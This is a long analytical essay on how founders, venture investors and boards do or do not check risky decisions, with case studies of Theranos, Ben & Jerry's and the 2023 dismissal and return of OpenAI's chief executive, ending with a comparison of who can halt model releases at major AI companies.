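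We can't tell from one accident how often founders ignore good advice, or whether boards ignore it less often. At Morton Thiokol, managers who weren't founders overruled their engineers the night before *Challenger* was lost. OceanGate also had a board, which did not stop the dives. Adams and colleagues warn against designing rules for companies around isolated extreme cases, which applies to *Titan* as much as to Berkshire Hathaway. A fair comparison would include founders who rejected a safety objection and were right, and others who listened and cancelled a project that would have been safe. Investigators rarely write reports about these cases because there was no accident to investigate.

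## Do investors correct a founder's errors?

A founder who can overrule the board may still depend on other people's money. Young technology companies get much of it from venture capital firms, which manage funds for pension schemes, universities and other large institutions, and use them to buy stakes in start-ups. If a founder's mistake ruins a company, the fund loses its investment, so its managers have a reason to look for mistakes and stop them.

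Investors can inspect the accounts, test the product and talk to customers before they invest, and they can pay in stages. *Risk-Seeking Governance* (Broughman and Wansley, 2023) explains that they usually provide enough money for twelve to twenty-four months and agree on targets for the company to meet before the next round. If the company misses those targets, the investors can refuse to pay more, and other funds will want to know why they refused.

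The firm that leads a funding round usually gets a seat on the board, and its contract may give it a veto over particular decisions, such as selling the company below a certain price. But Ewens and Malenko (2025), in *Board Dynamics Over the Startup Life Cycle*, point out that a veto only lets investors block a decision. They can't use it to dismiss the founder or make the company withdraw a product. They couldn't use it to stop the release of a dangerous AI model unless the contract covered releases.

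Investors can also sell their shares or decline to buy more. This limits their losses but may not correct the founder's errors. According to Broughman and Wansley, venture investors almost never criticise founders in public, even after deciding not to invest. A fund that finds a serious flaw may therefore leave without disclosing it publicly, and the next fund has to find it independently.

Funding a company in stages can even cause mistakes. If a founder has three months of money left and has promised investors a release before the next round, the founder is under pressure to release even if testers warn against it.

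### Who controls a start-up's board?

Ewens and Malenko used regulatory filings and commercial databases to identify the board members of 7,780 American start-ups between 2002 and 2017. The average board had 4.5 members: about two investors, 1.7 executives (often founders) and 0.8 independent directors.

After the first round of venture financing, founders and other executives held a majority of board seats at 47% of companies. After the second, neither executives nor investors held a majority at 36%, typically because the board had two executives, two investors and one independent director. By the fourth round, investors held a majority at 62%.

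Ewens and Malenko think the independent director's role is to mediate between founders and investors. Each side worries that the other will take advantage of it, for example over when to sell the company, so both may prefer to give a neutral person the casting vote. Independent directors were 19% more likely to be on the board if one of the first investors had often replaced chief executives elsewhere, and less likely if the founder and the investors had worked together before.

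A casting vote is fairer than control by one side, but it doesn't make the board as accurate as five independent judges. Suppose each director is right 70% of the time. Five directors voting independently would reach the right majority decision 84% of the time. If the executives always vote together and the investors always oppose them, the independent director decides alone, and the board is right only 70% of the time.

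Founders have also kept control for longer. After the second round, investors controlled 60% of boards at start-ups that first raised venture capital in 2003, but only about 25% at those that first raised it in 2013. Ewens and Malenko attribute this largely to founders' greater bargaining power. Investors had more money to invest, and from 2006 cloud computing let software companies rent computers instead of buying them, so they needed less money at the start. Investor control became less common in the industries where renting saved the most money.

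If that explanation is right, the rise of founder control is poor evidence that founders make fewer mistakes. Investors may have accepted it because they would otherwise have lost the deal. Frontier AI companies need a great deal of money, which should strengthen investors' position, yet Anthropic's founders still hold just over half of the votes on most matters. Founders with such needs can evidently keep control if enough investors are eager to fund them.

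### What happens when investors replace a founder?

*Founder Replacement and Startup Performance* (Ewens and Marx, 2017) examined 11,929 venture-backed companies, about 15% of which replaced at least one founder. The companies that replaced a founder were less likely to go public or find a buyer, but that could be because investors step in when a company is already in trouble.

To separate cause from effect, Ewens and Marx used changes in the law on non-compete agreements, which stop employees from joining a rival. Stricter enforcement of these agreements makes it harder to hire an experienced manager to replace a founder. The researchers compared companies before and after legal changes in 14 states and concluded that replacing a founder made a stock market listing or an attractive sale more likely. The benefit seemed greater when the founder left the company altogether.

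This method isn't perfect, because stricter agreements also make engineers harder to hire, which could hurt a start-up whoever runs it. But *Prominent Investors Do Startups a Favor by Booting Their CEOs* (2016) also found large improvements after prominent investors brought in a new chief executive, often an outsider who had run a start-up before.

Evidence from Denmark is more mixed. *New Firm Performance and the Replacement of Founder-CEOs* (Chen, 2021) found that, among 4,172 start-ups, those that replaced their founder were much more likely to fail, but those that survived grew considerably faster. One explanation is that the weakest companies change leaders because the founder is struggling, and the strongest because they have outgrown the founder's abilities.

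Investors seem to replace founders less often than they once did. Broughman and Wansley cite a study from the mid-1990s in which 40% of founders had lost the top job within forty months. Among companies that first raised venture capital between 2004 and 2014, only about 15% had replaced the founder with an outsider within four years. The samples differ, so the real decline may be smaller. Still, some firms now advertise their restraint, such as Peter Thiel's Founders Fund, which has a policy of never removing founders.

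Investors who serve as directors may help start-ups more by raising money than by correcting mistakes. *Irreplaceable Venture Capitalists* (Ewens and Sosyura, 2023) compares start-ups that lost an investor director to death from natural causes or an accident with others backed by the same venture firm. The loss raised the chance of failure over the next three years by 6.7 percentage points, from an average of 31%, and made the start-up 17% less likely to raise another round. There was no significant change in how often the company replaced its chief executive.

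Ewens and Sosyura's result suggests that a particular director's contacts and reputation are harder to replace than their oversight. It doesn't prove that investors fail to supervise founders, because the venture firm normally sent a new director who could supervise them equally well.

All these studies measure survival, growth or a profitable sale, so they can't show whether a new chief executive is more careful about dangerous products than the founder was.

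### Why investors may want more risk

Broughman and Wansley think investors often push founders to take more risks, rather than restraining them as is usually assumed. A venture fund makes most of its money from a few huge successes. In data from one large institution that had invested in many funds, about 6% of investments produced about 60% of the returns. Ewens and Marx cite a study of more than 22,000 venture-backed start-ups in which 75% ended up worth nothing and only 0.39% reached a value of $500 million or more.

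The managers' pay adds to their appetite for risk. They typically keep 20% of a fund's profits but don't pay for any of its losses. Suppose a fund would otherwise break even, and its managers can take a bet with equal chances of gaining or losing $500 million. On average, the fund gains nothing from the bet, but the managers gain $50 million, because they have a 50% chance of receiving $100 million.

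Founders have more to fear from failure than investors do because most of their wealth is in one company. Suppose a fund has paid $50 million for half of a start-up and, when the company is sold, can take either its $50 million back first or half of the price. A safe plan would lead to a sale for $60 million, which gives the fund $50 million and the founder $10 million. A risky plan has a 10% chance of leading to a sale for $1.2 billion and otherwise leaves the company worthless. On average, the risky plan is worth $60 million to each of them. But the founder would have a 90% chance of getting nothing, while a fund with twenty such stakes could expect about two successes.

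Many founders would prefer the safe $10 million, but Broughman and Wansley argue that investors win them over with an unspoken bargain. The founder pursues rapid growth, and in return the investors let the founder sell some shares early, keep the job if the company struggles, and find a respectable way out if it fails. The growth may depend on shortcuts such as launching unfinished products or neglecting legal obligations. Some start-ups sell an illegal product in the hope that it will become so popular that the law is changed.

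In several cases, investors have failed to restrain a founder. Investor directors at the taxi company Uber tolerated a series of scandals under Travis Kalanick, and the board of the office-rental company WeWork accepted Adam Neumann's self-dealing. The venture firms that backed the cryptocurrency exchange FTX took no board seats and did not notice that the company was stealing billions of dollars from its customers.

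Competition between investors could also explain much of their leniency, as Ewens and Malenko's findings suggest. Broughman and Wansley accept that competition matters, but ask why investors don't just offer founders a higher price for their shares. They answer that a higher price would leave the founder owning more of the company, and so bearing more of the risk. This is plausible, but they illustrate their theoretical model with examples rather than testing it.

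Business risk also differs from danger to the public. A plan that could make the owners rich becomes a problem when it could also hurt people who never agreed to take part.

### When the owners gain and everyone together loses

Suppose a company can release a model with a 90% chance of earning $10 billion and a 10% chance of causing $200 billion of harm. The company can lose at most $50 billion, because after that it is bankrupt and the law doesn't make shareholders pay the rest.

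| | If it goes well (90%) | If it goes badly (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | +$10 billion | −$50 billion | +$4 billion |
| Everyone else | 0 | −$150 billion | −$15 billion |
| All together | +$10 billion | −$200 billion | −$11 billion |

The owners expect to gain $4 billion, while everyone together expects to lose $11 billion. A board that serves only shareholders would approve the release too, even if every director knew the exact odds, because it would leave out three quarters of the harm.

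The owners gain on average from the release if the chance of disaster is below about 16.7%, but everyone together gains only if it is below about 4.8%. The gap is wider at a company with less to lose. If this one were worth only $5 billion, its owners would gain on average at any chance of disaster below about 67%.

The table leaves out any benefit to customers. If a successful release were worth more than about $12 billion to them, releasing would be worthwhile overall at these odds. Some owners would also lose more than the table shows. A pension fund with shares in hospitals and banks would lose money on those too if an attack shut them down. But these losses would be a small part of the $150 billion, and a venture fund's managers earn their share of profits from that fund alone.

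A founder with enough votes could still refuse the release. But a founder who cared only about the value of the shares would approve it, and the investors would have no financial reason to object.

### Theranos

Investors can fail to correct a founder even when their own money is at stake. Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos, which claimed it could run a full range of laboratory tests on a small blood sample. She controlled a majority of the votes. According to Fortune (2025), she raised nearly $1 billion from investors including the software billionaire Larry Ellison, the media owner Rupert Murdoch and the Walton family of Walmart.

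Elizabeth Holmes used Theranos's eminent board to help win over investors. Its best-known members were former statesmen and military leaders, including James Mattis, a retired general who later became defence secretary. They could vouch for Holmes's character and introduce her to officials in Washington, but they were not specialists in blood testing, so they were poorly placed to tell whether the company's machine worked.

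Theranos's blood-testing technology didn't work, according to testimony from former directors of its laboratory that CBS News described. The company was running at least some of its tests on competitors' machines, as Fortune (2018) recounted, and the Wall Street Journal, not an investor, exposed this in 2015. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) later accused the founder, Elizabeth Holmes, and the company's former president, Ramesh Balwani, of raising more than $700 million through fraud. The SEC's *Theranos, CEO Holmes, and Former President Balwani Charged With Massive Fraud* (2018) also announced that Holmes had agreed to give up her voting control. She neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

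In 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of lying to investors and acquitted her of fraud charges relating to patients. A separate jury convicted Balwani of defrauding both groups. In *USA v. Holmes* (Nguyen, 2025), a federal appeals court upheld the convictions and an order to repay $452 million.

The investors were lied to, and lies are harder to detect than honest mistakes. Even so, they invested without establishing that the machine could do what Holmes claimed. An independent laboratory could have run the same blood samples on the Theranos machine and on standard equipment and compared the results. Each investor may have assumed that the famous directors or the other investors had already checked.

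Holmes's voting control made the problem worse, because a director who discovered that the machine didn't work could not have removed her without her consent. But taking away her votes would not have been enough, because somebody with the power to stop her would still have had to find out about the machine.

### Do mission-minded boards give way or go too far?

If shareholders can gain from a release that harms everyone else, a company might give the final say to directors whom investors can't easily replace. Legal scholars disagree about how such boards are likely to fail.

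*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, which the Harvard Law Review published in 2025, argues that commercial pressure gradually weakens the governance structures meant to keep AI companies responsible. The phrase "amoral drift" comes from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales. They imagined a bidder who offers to buy a responsible company and make it more profitable by polluting more. Each small shareholder may dislike the plan but sell anyway, knowing that a few shares will hardly affect the outcome. Managers who fear such a bid may lower the company's standards before anyone makes an offer.

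OpenAI and Anthropic protected their boards from shareholders, but according to the Harvard article, "superstakeholders" now pose the greater threat. These are employees paid partly in shares, and technology companies that supply computing power as well as money. They want profits as ordinary shareholders do, but they can also cripple the company by leaving or by cutting off its computing power. OpenAI's employees sold shares in February 2024 at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before, so they had a lot to lose if a cautious board slowed its growth.

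The article's main evidence is that employees and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, helped bring back Sam Altman after the board dismissed him in 2023. The article describes its explanation of those events as partly speculation, and a single reversal can't establish a gradual drift. It also cites more encouraging research on companies owned by charitable foundations, which are more common in Europe. These companies have been fairly profitable, and some scholars think this form of ownership helps protect a company's mission.

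In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) worry that directors who don't answer to investors may instead do too much. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed that independent directors could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. These directors would choose their own successors. For about twenty years, the two sides settled their disputes in private.

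In July 2021, Ben & Jerry's directors announced over Unilever's objections that the company would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract, because they did not want the ice cream sold in the occupied Palestinian territories. At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell their investments in Unilever, and customers and politicians attacked the company. Unilever's market value soon fell by almost $10 billion, although it had also just published disappointing results. In 2022, Unilever gave the licensee the permanent right to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories. Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble", because the directors harmed investors and brought about the opposite of what they wanted.

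Their other example is OpenAI's failed attempt to dismiss Altman. They acknowledge that two companies are too few to prove that such boards always fail. They also acknowledge that Fried was an expert witness in an arbitration connected with one of the disputes they discuss.

The Ben & Jerry's case also gives some support to the theory of drift. The directors failed because Unilever controlled the finances and operations and could get around them. If the directors had fully controlled the company, they might have carried out their policy, whatever it cost investors. The episode is therefore good evidence that directors can misjudge how much power they have, but weaker evidence that they would have done less harm if investors had been able to dismiss them.

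Fried and Reiter noted in May 2026 that Anthropic had limited this risk with a "kill switch", which allows a large enough majority of investors to remove the people who guard its mission. They accept that the switch also makes those guardians less able to protect the public. In the invented example, guardians who blocked the release would save society as a whole an average of $11 billion but cost the owners $4 billion, so investors would have a reason to remove them for making the right decision.

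## What happened when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive?

In 2023 a nonprofit's board controlled OpenAI, and a majority of the directors could dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman. Investors had no vote on who sat on the board, and Altman had no supervoting shares. The board dismissed him on 17 November. Five days later he was back, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him were leaving the board.

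Much of the evidence about those days comes from a lawsuit that Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now owns a competitor, filed against the company and Altman in 2024. He accused them of abandoning OpenAI's charitable mission, and the case produced thousands of pages of messages and sworn testimony. In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, so its verdict did not settle whether the testimony about Altman was true. Most of the witnesses also had interests of their own to protect. Ilya Sutskever, who voted for the dismissal, has since founded another AI company, still has a financial interest in OpenAI, and thought OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers.

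### The board and the complaints

OpenAI had nine directors at the start of 2023. Three left during the year, and nobody replaced them.

| Director | Other role | What happened to them |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Co-founder and chief executive | Lost his job and board seat, then returned as chief executive |
| Greg Brockman | Co-founder and president | Lost his board seat, resigned in protest, then returned as president |
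| Ilya Sutskever | Co-founder and chief scientist | Voted for the dismissal, changed sides, left the board |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora, a question-and-answer website | Voted for the dismissal, stayed on the board |
| Helen Toner | Strategy director at a research centre on technology and security | Voted for the dismissal, left the board |
| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | Voted for the dismissal, left the board |

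The directors had been arguing about the board's membership for months. Toner testified that in April 2023 Altman suggested D'Angelo should step down (quoted in Heath, 2026, *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*). Altman cited a conflict of interest because one of Quora's products used AI models from OpenAI and its competitors. Toner replied that the board had already agreed to rule out only people closely involved with companies that trained competing models. She came to believe that Altman and Brockman wanted D'Angelo gone because he had started to supervise the company more actively.

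The board was also deadlocked over adding an expert on AI safety. One candidate was Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's foundation almost three years later. Toner said Altman stalled and generally proposed people with a background in commercial start-ups.

McCauley testified that this deadlock made the directors' concerns worse, and agreed that five other incidents had also contributed to the dismissal:

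- Altman told the board that a safety committee had approved three changes to GPT-4, OpenAI's most advanced model at the time. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Toner later learned that it had approved only one.
- He did not tell the board about a test of GPT-4 in India that had gone ahead without the committee's review.
- He did not tell the board before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Toner testified that the directors learned of it from social media, as the Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* reported.
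- He wrongly claimed that McCauley had said Toner should obviously leave the board.
- He wrongly claimed that OpenAI's lawyers had told him a newer model, GPT-4 Turbo, did not need a safety review.

Sutskever gave the directors much more material. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he says he had considered removing Altman for at least a year but thought it impossible while most directors were friendly with Altman. After the three departures, he discussed his concerns with D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley, and they asked him for evidence. He wrote a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He sent it only to those three, in a form that would disappear, because he feared Altman would find a way to stop the discussions.

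Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer. She had given Altman a written list of complaints about his management a year earlier. Murati said at the trial that her concern was about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another", according to the Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

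### From the vote to Altman's return

On 16 November, Sutskever, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive. They told Altman the next day, minutes before announcing it, and also removed Brockman from the board. Their public statement, quoted by Fortune (2023), gave no examples but said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board, "hindering its ability to exercise its responsibilities".

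Brockman resigned within hours. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, but Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, learned of the dismissal too late to influence it. Venture investors began to press for Altman's return. One of them, Thrive Capital, had been about to lead a purchase of shares, many from employees, that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The dismissal put that sale at risk.

That weekend the directors also held a call with Anthropic's leaders about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever was very unhappy about the idea and recalled that the other directors were much more open to it. The talks ended quickly because of practical obstacles.

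The board had just put Murati in charge, but she was soon working to bring Altman back. On Sunday the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming service Twitch. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) describes 78 text messages between Murati and Altman that night. When Altman asked how the talks were going, Murati answered that they were "directionally very bad."

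Nadella offered jobs at Microsoft to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. On Monday 745 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Murati's name came first, and Sutskever signed too. Late on Tuesday the two sides agreed that Altman would return under a new board: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, the economist Larry Summers, and D'Angelo. Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back at that point, and Altman agreed to an investigation.

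### Was the board right about Altman?

Altman has never accepted the directors' account. The Mendocino Voice reported that when Musk's lawyer told Altman in court that Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley had all testified that he lied or misled them, he said he did not agree. In a message on the night of his return, reproduced in *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* (Nadella, 2023), he wrote that he had acted "in service of keeping this team and its mission together".

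Altman can also point to the outside review by the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and went through more than 30,000 documents. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, WilmerHale found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". But it also found that the board had acted within its discretion and had described its reasons accurately in public.

That does not clear Altman, because a board can have good reasons to dismiss someone without being obliged to. The summary includes no finding on whether he misled the directors, and OpenAI did not publish the full report, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024). Taylor and Summers had chosen WilmerHale and supervised its work. McCauley testified that she doubted Taylor could be impartial, partly because Altman had proposed him as a director. Sutskever said he knew of no reason to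 doubt Taylor's or Summers's independence.

The weakest part of the board's case was Sutskever's memo. It reported what Murati had heard from Brad Lightcap, another executive, about Altman's departure from an earlier job, but Sutskever never asked Lightcap. He also didn't speak to Jason Kwon, the executive whose opinion on the GPT-4 Turbo review Altman had allegedly misreported. When asked why he had not spoken to people named in the memo, Sutskever said it had not occurred to him. He had fully believed Murati, and said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". Murati later repeated the claim about GPT-4 Turbo under oath (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). But in November 2023 her complaints and Sutskever's were largely the same evidence, so if she had misunderstood something, both would have been wrong.

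The directors knew some things without relying on Murati, however. They knew whether anyone had told them about ChatGPT, and McCauley knew what she herself had said about Toner. At a dinner, D'Angelo heard questions about OpenAI's start-up fund and asked for details. The directors then learned that Altman owned the fund, although he was supposed to be a director with no financial interest in OpenAI. Altman said he did not benefit from the fund.

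Each incident could have an innocent explanation, such as carelessness or a misunderstanding, so the strength of the case against Altman depends largely on how many separate pieces of evidence the directors had. Suppose they initially thought he was ten times as likely to be careless as to be habitually misleading them, and that each incident was twice as likely if he was misleading them as if he was careless. Six unrelated incidents would raise the chance of habitual deception from 9% to 86%. If the six amounted to only three separate pieces of evidence, the chance would be 44%.

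On this evidence the directors had reasonable grounds to distrust Altman. The evidence can't settle whether he lied deliberately, but the distrust was a serious problem either way, because the board learned most of what it knew from him. Piedmont Exedra reported that David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, went further at the trial, saying that a board cannot accept a chief executive who releases a model without a safety review and falsely says that none was needed, even if the model turns out to be safe. But Musk's lawyers were paying Schizer, and he was assuming that their version of events was true. Sutskever testified that he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review.

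Soon after the dismissal, Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, blamed the directors' belief in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and has long worried about AI. He argued that they could have delayed AI's benefits. The evidence about the directors' motives mostly counts against him. WilmerHale found that neither product safety nor the pace of development had prompted the decision, and Toner also said it was about trust, not AI safety, according to Fortune (2023). But trust and safety are hard to separate here, since three of the six incidents concerned safety reviews.

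Khosla's criticism fits better with how some directors weighed the company's survival. Executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that the company's destruction could be consistent with the mission. He disagreed with her at the time, though he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right.

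### Was the procedure sound?

WilmerHale found that the directors had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning important partners, conducting a full inquiry, or giving Altman a chance to answer. Sutskever also called the process rushed and said the board was inexperienced "in board matters".

The directors had some reason to hurry. Altman had already tried to move D'Angelo off the board. In October 2023 Toner published an article that criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic, and Sutskever discussed with Altman whether she should leave, at one point supporting the idea. If any one of the four had left, their majority would have shrunk to three to two.

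Fear of losing that majority explains why the directors did not confront Altman first, but not why they said so little after dismissing him. Nadella testified that he couldn't get clear answers about the directors' reasons and called the episode "amateur city", according to Courthouse News. Giving examples might have exposed their sources or invited a lawsuit, but they could have prepared for both risks before the vote.

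The board also depended heavily on Murati without securing her public support. Toner testified that Murati showed no interest in telling her team how much her complaints had contributed to the decision. Murati wanted the board to make the dismissal look legitimate, but Toner thought only Murati could do that. In testimony quoted by Field, Toner said Murati had held back to find out which way the wind was blowing and "didn't realize that she was the wind". In Asch's experiments, people were much more willing to resist a majority when they had a single ally, so one respected executive's support might have made a difference inside OpenAI too.

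Nobody in the discussions had a reason to argue for Altman. Keeping a chief executive out of talks about his own dismissal is normal, but the four directors also kept out Brockman, the only other director likely to object. Their clearest mistake was misjudging how the staff would react, a question a critic might have raised. WilmerHale found that they expected the dismissal to ease the company's management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilise the company. Sutskever had not expected employees to feel strongly either way, but within three days about 97% of them had threatened to leave.

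The two insiders who knew the complaints about Altman best, Murati and Sutskever, both ended up supporting his return. Murati had supplied much of the evidence, and she told Altman that the directors had taken her through all their reasons. Sutskever had written the memo. According to Heath, he changed sides because he thought OpenAI would be destroyed, which is different from deciding that he had been wrong about Altman. Some people conclude that the board judged Altman reasonably and merely explained itself badly. The employees' letter gives this some support, since they criticised how the board had dismissed him. A fuller explanation might have persuaded other employees, but it would not have removed Sutskever's fear for the company.

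### Legal authority and effective power

OpenAI's rules let a majority of directors remove any other director without notice, and WilmerHale did not question the board's right to dismiss Altman. But the directors could not make anyone work for his successor. As the staff threatened to leave, a company lawyer told Toner, by her account, that the dismissal might ruin OpenAI and that she would breach her legal duties if she did not resign at once. She refused to reverse her decision under that pressure.

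Microsoft's offer made the employees' threat much more believable because it let them leave as a group and keep working for Altman. Heath describes a message from Lightcap that put the cost of compensating employees for their OpenAI shares at about $25 billion, or $29 billion including Sutskever's. Nadella said he made the offer because employees were already planning to quit together, while Musk accused Microsoft of helping to engineer a "coup", according to California Insider's *Microsoft CEO testifies in Oakland trial, defends partnership with OpenAI*.

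It also greatly reduced what the directors could achieve by holding firm. If they had let OpenAI collapse, many of the same researchers would probably have built the same technology at Microsoft, where no nonprofit board could have stopped them. Toner may have been right that closing a company could sometimes serve its mission, but closing OpenAI might have moved the danger to a company over which the directors had no authority.

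The 745 employees who signed did not each judge Altman independently. They had shares to sell and knew little about the board's reasons, and once most of their colleagues had signed, refusing was riskier than signing. Toner later said that many staff feared retaliation if they didn't support Altman. Nobody knows how many would have left, but the directors could not safely assume that most were bluffing.

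Microsoft also influenced the choice of new directors. GeekWire reported that Nadella objected to two candidates because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors and suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation. She joined the board in March 2024. Nadella testified that Altman and others at OpenAI had asked for his opinion and that the board could have ignored it.

The general lesson this case best supports is that a board's legal authority can fail when staff and investors are free to leave. Altman had founder control without special voting rights because he had enough influence over employees and investors to prevail over the board. That influence did not depend on whether the complaints against him were true.

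A board therefore has to judge whether its decision will last as well as whether it is right. Suppose that replacing a chief executive does 10 units of good if it lasts, but 20 units of harm if the staff reverse it, because he returns with more power and the directors who oversaw him leave the board. Even directors who are certain that he should go should then dismiss him only if the decision has more than a two-thirds chance of lasting.

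### Was the outcome good?

Investors did very well. In 2025, OpenAI's shares sold at a price that valued the company at $500 billion, almost six times its valuation in the share sale that the dismissal had threatened. But ChatGPT was already popular by the time of the dismissal, and the company might also have grown rapidly under another chief executive.

The effects on safety are harder to judge. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's preparations for highly capable AI, testified that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones. She left after learning that the company would dissolve her team at the end of 2024. But the new board created an anonymous hotline for whistleblowers, tightened its rules on conflicts of interest and added committees. OpenAI changed its structure again in 2025.

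Whether Altman's return was for the better also depends on what would have happened without it. Shear might have kept enough staff to run a smaller and more cautious OpenAI, or most of them might have followed Altman to Microsoft. Nobody can tell which was more likely, so neither OpenAI's later success nor later concerns about safety can show whether the directors were right about Altman.

### Would different directors have changed the result?

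The four directors who dismissed Altman, two women and two men, were an AI scientist, the head of a software company, a policy researcher and an entrepreneur. They seem to have lacked experience of removing a powerful chief executive and handling the reaction from employees, investors and lawyers. A lack of operating experience is too simple an explanation for the result, because D'Angelo ran a company and Sutskever knew OpenAI's research from the inside.

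Altman had tried to remove D'Angelo from the board, had discussed removing Toner, and had recently reduced Sutskever's responsibilities. All three directors therefore had a personal reason to want him gone, although his attempts to remove directors were also evidence of how he treated oversight. Sutskever held about $4 billion in OpenAI shares, which gave him a financial reason to keep Altman. No director represented Microsoft or the other investors. This protected the board from investor pressure until the dismissal, but it also meant that nobody on the board could explain how investors would respond.

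The vote probably would not have taken place if the three directors who left in 2023 had stayed, because Altman's opponents would have needed five votes out of nine and had only four. Sutskever waited until the opponents had a majority, so the timing of the dismissal depended on who had left the board as well as on what Altman had done.

It is less clear that different board members could have made the dismissal last. Another safety expert might have strengthened the directors' case against Altman, but would not have given the staff or Microsoft more reason to accept the dismissal. An experienced company director or employment lawyer might have insisted on interviewing Kwon and Lightcap, asked Murati to commit herself in writing, and found out which senior researchers would stay. If too few would, the board could have demanded an outside investigation and two new independent directors while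 it could still threaten to dismiss Altman.

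## Can the boards of AI companies stop a dangerous decision now?

OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023 but could not make the dismissal last. We can therefore learn from a board's formal powers what it could try, but not whether it would prevail over a founder. The table compares five companies that develop advanced AI models, as of late 2026.

| Company | Who appoints the directors | Who decides on a release | Who else has a stated power to halt one |
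|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation | The chief executive or a delegate, after advice from an internal safety group | The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee |
| Anthropic | An independent trust elects four of seven. Shareholders elect the other three, and the founders have 50.1% of those votes | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the trust, but only where company policy requires their approval |
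| SpaceX, which owns xAI | Elon Musk, through his shares | Not clearly stated | No board committee named |
| Meta | Shareholders, with Mark Zuckerberg controlling about 60% of the votes | A leadership team | No board committee named |
| Google | Shareholders of its parent, Alphabet, which has supervoting shares | Governance bodies that Google does not name | No board committee named |

In principle, a majority of the directors at any of these companies could forbid a release, because a board has general authority over the business. But the directors would have to hear about the danger in time, and the people who appoint them would have to tolerate the decision.

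### OpenAI's two boards

OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025. *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of the corporation but appoints and can remove all its directors. OpenAI agreed to this in a memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general.

Under the same memorandum, the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order changes to safety procedures and halt a release, even if the model meets OpenAI's safety thresholds.

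However, Altman, or someone designated in his place, first decides whether each model is safe enough to release, after an internal Safety Advisory Group has assessed its risks and recommended safeguards. The release then goes ahead unless the committee steps in.

Suppose the committee has an 80% chance of hearing about a serious flaw, an 80% chance of then agreeing that it justifies a halt, and an 80% chance of agreeing before the release. It would stop 51% of the flawed releases. If OpenAI needed the committee's approval first, the committee could not decide too late, and the figure would rise to 64%.

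Most of the people who supervise OpenAI's business also direct it. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, an assessment by campaigners who oppose the company's structure, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the commercial company's board. The other two are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano. OpenAI had a year under the memorandum to add a director who served only the Foundation, and it appointed Christiano about six weeks before the deadline.

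Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement offers stronger protection than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly giving out grants. But she thinks directors who sit on both boards will find it hard not to be "dazzled by the potential for profits". Some directors also have a stake in OpenAI's suppliers. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, Altman, Greg Brockman and Adam D'Angelo all held shares in Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the memorandum.

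One advantage of the overlap is that directors who sit on the commercial board learn about its plans directly. Christiano may have that advantage and more independence, because he attends the commercial board's meetings as a non-voting observer. He and Kolter are only two of the Foundation's eleven directors, but they have more influence on the smaller committee that can halt a release. It is less clear whether the committee's part-time members have enough staff to examine a model themselves, and outside groups have questioned this.

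### Anthropic's trust and its founders

The trust that elects four of Anthropic's seven directors is designed to have five trustees, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trustees can also remove the directors they appoint. Those four directors can outvote the other three only if they all agree.

The founders control the election of the other three directors through their single share. Lichtenberg explains that if most of them can't agree on how to vote, the share's votes follow the split among public shareholders. The share disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, therefore needs the support of most of the founders to control the share, though people who started a company together may well make many of the same errors.

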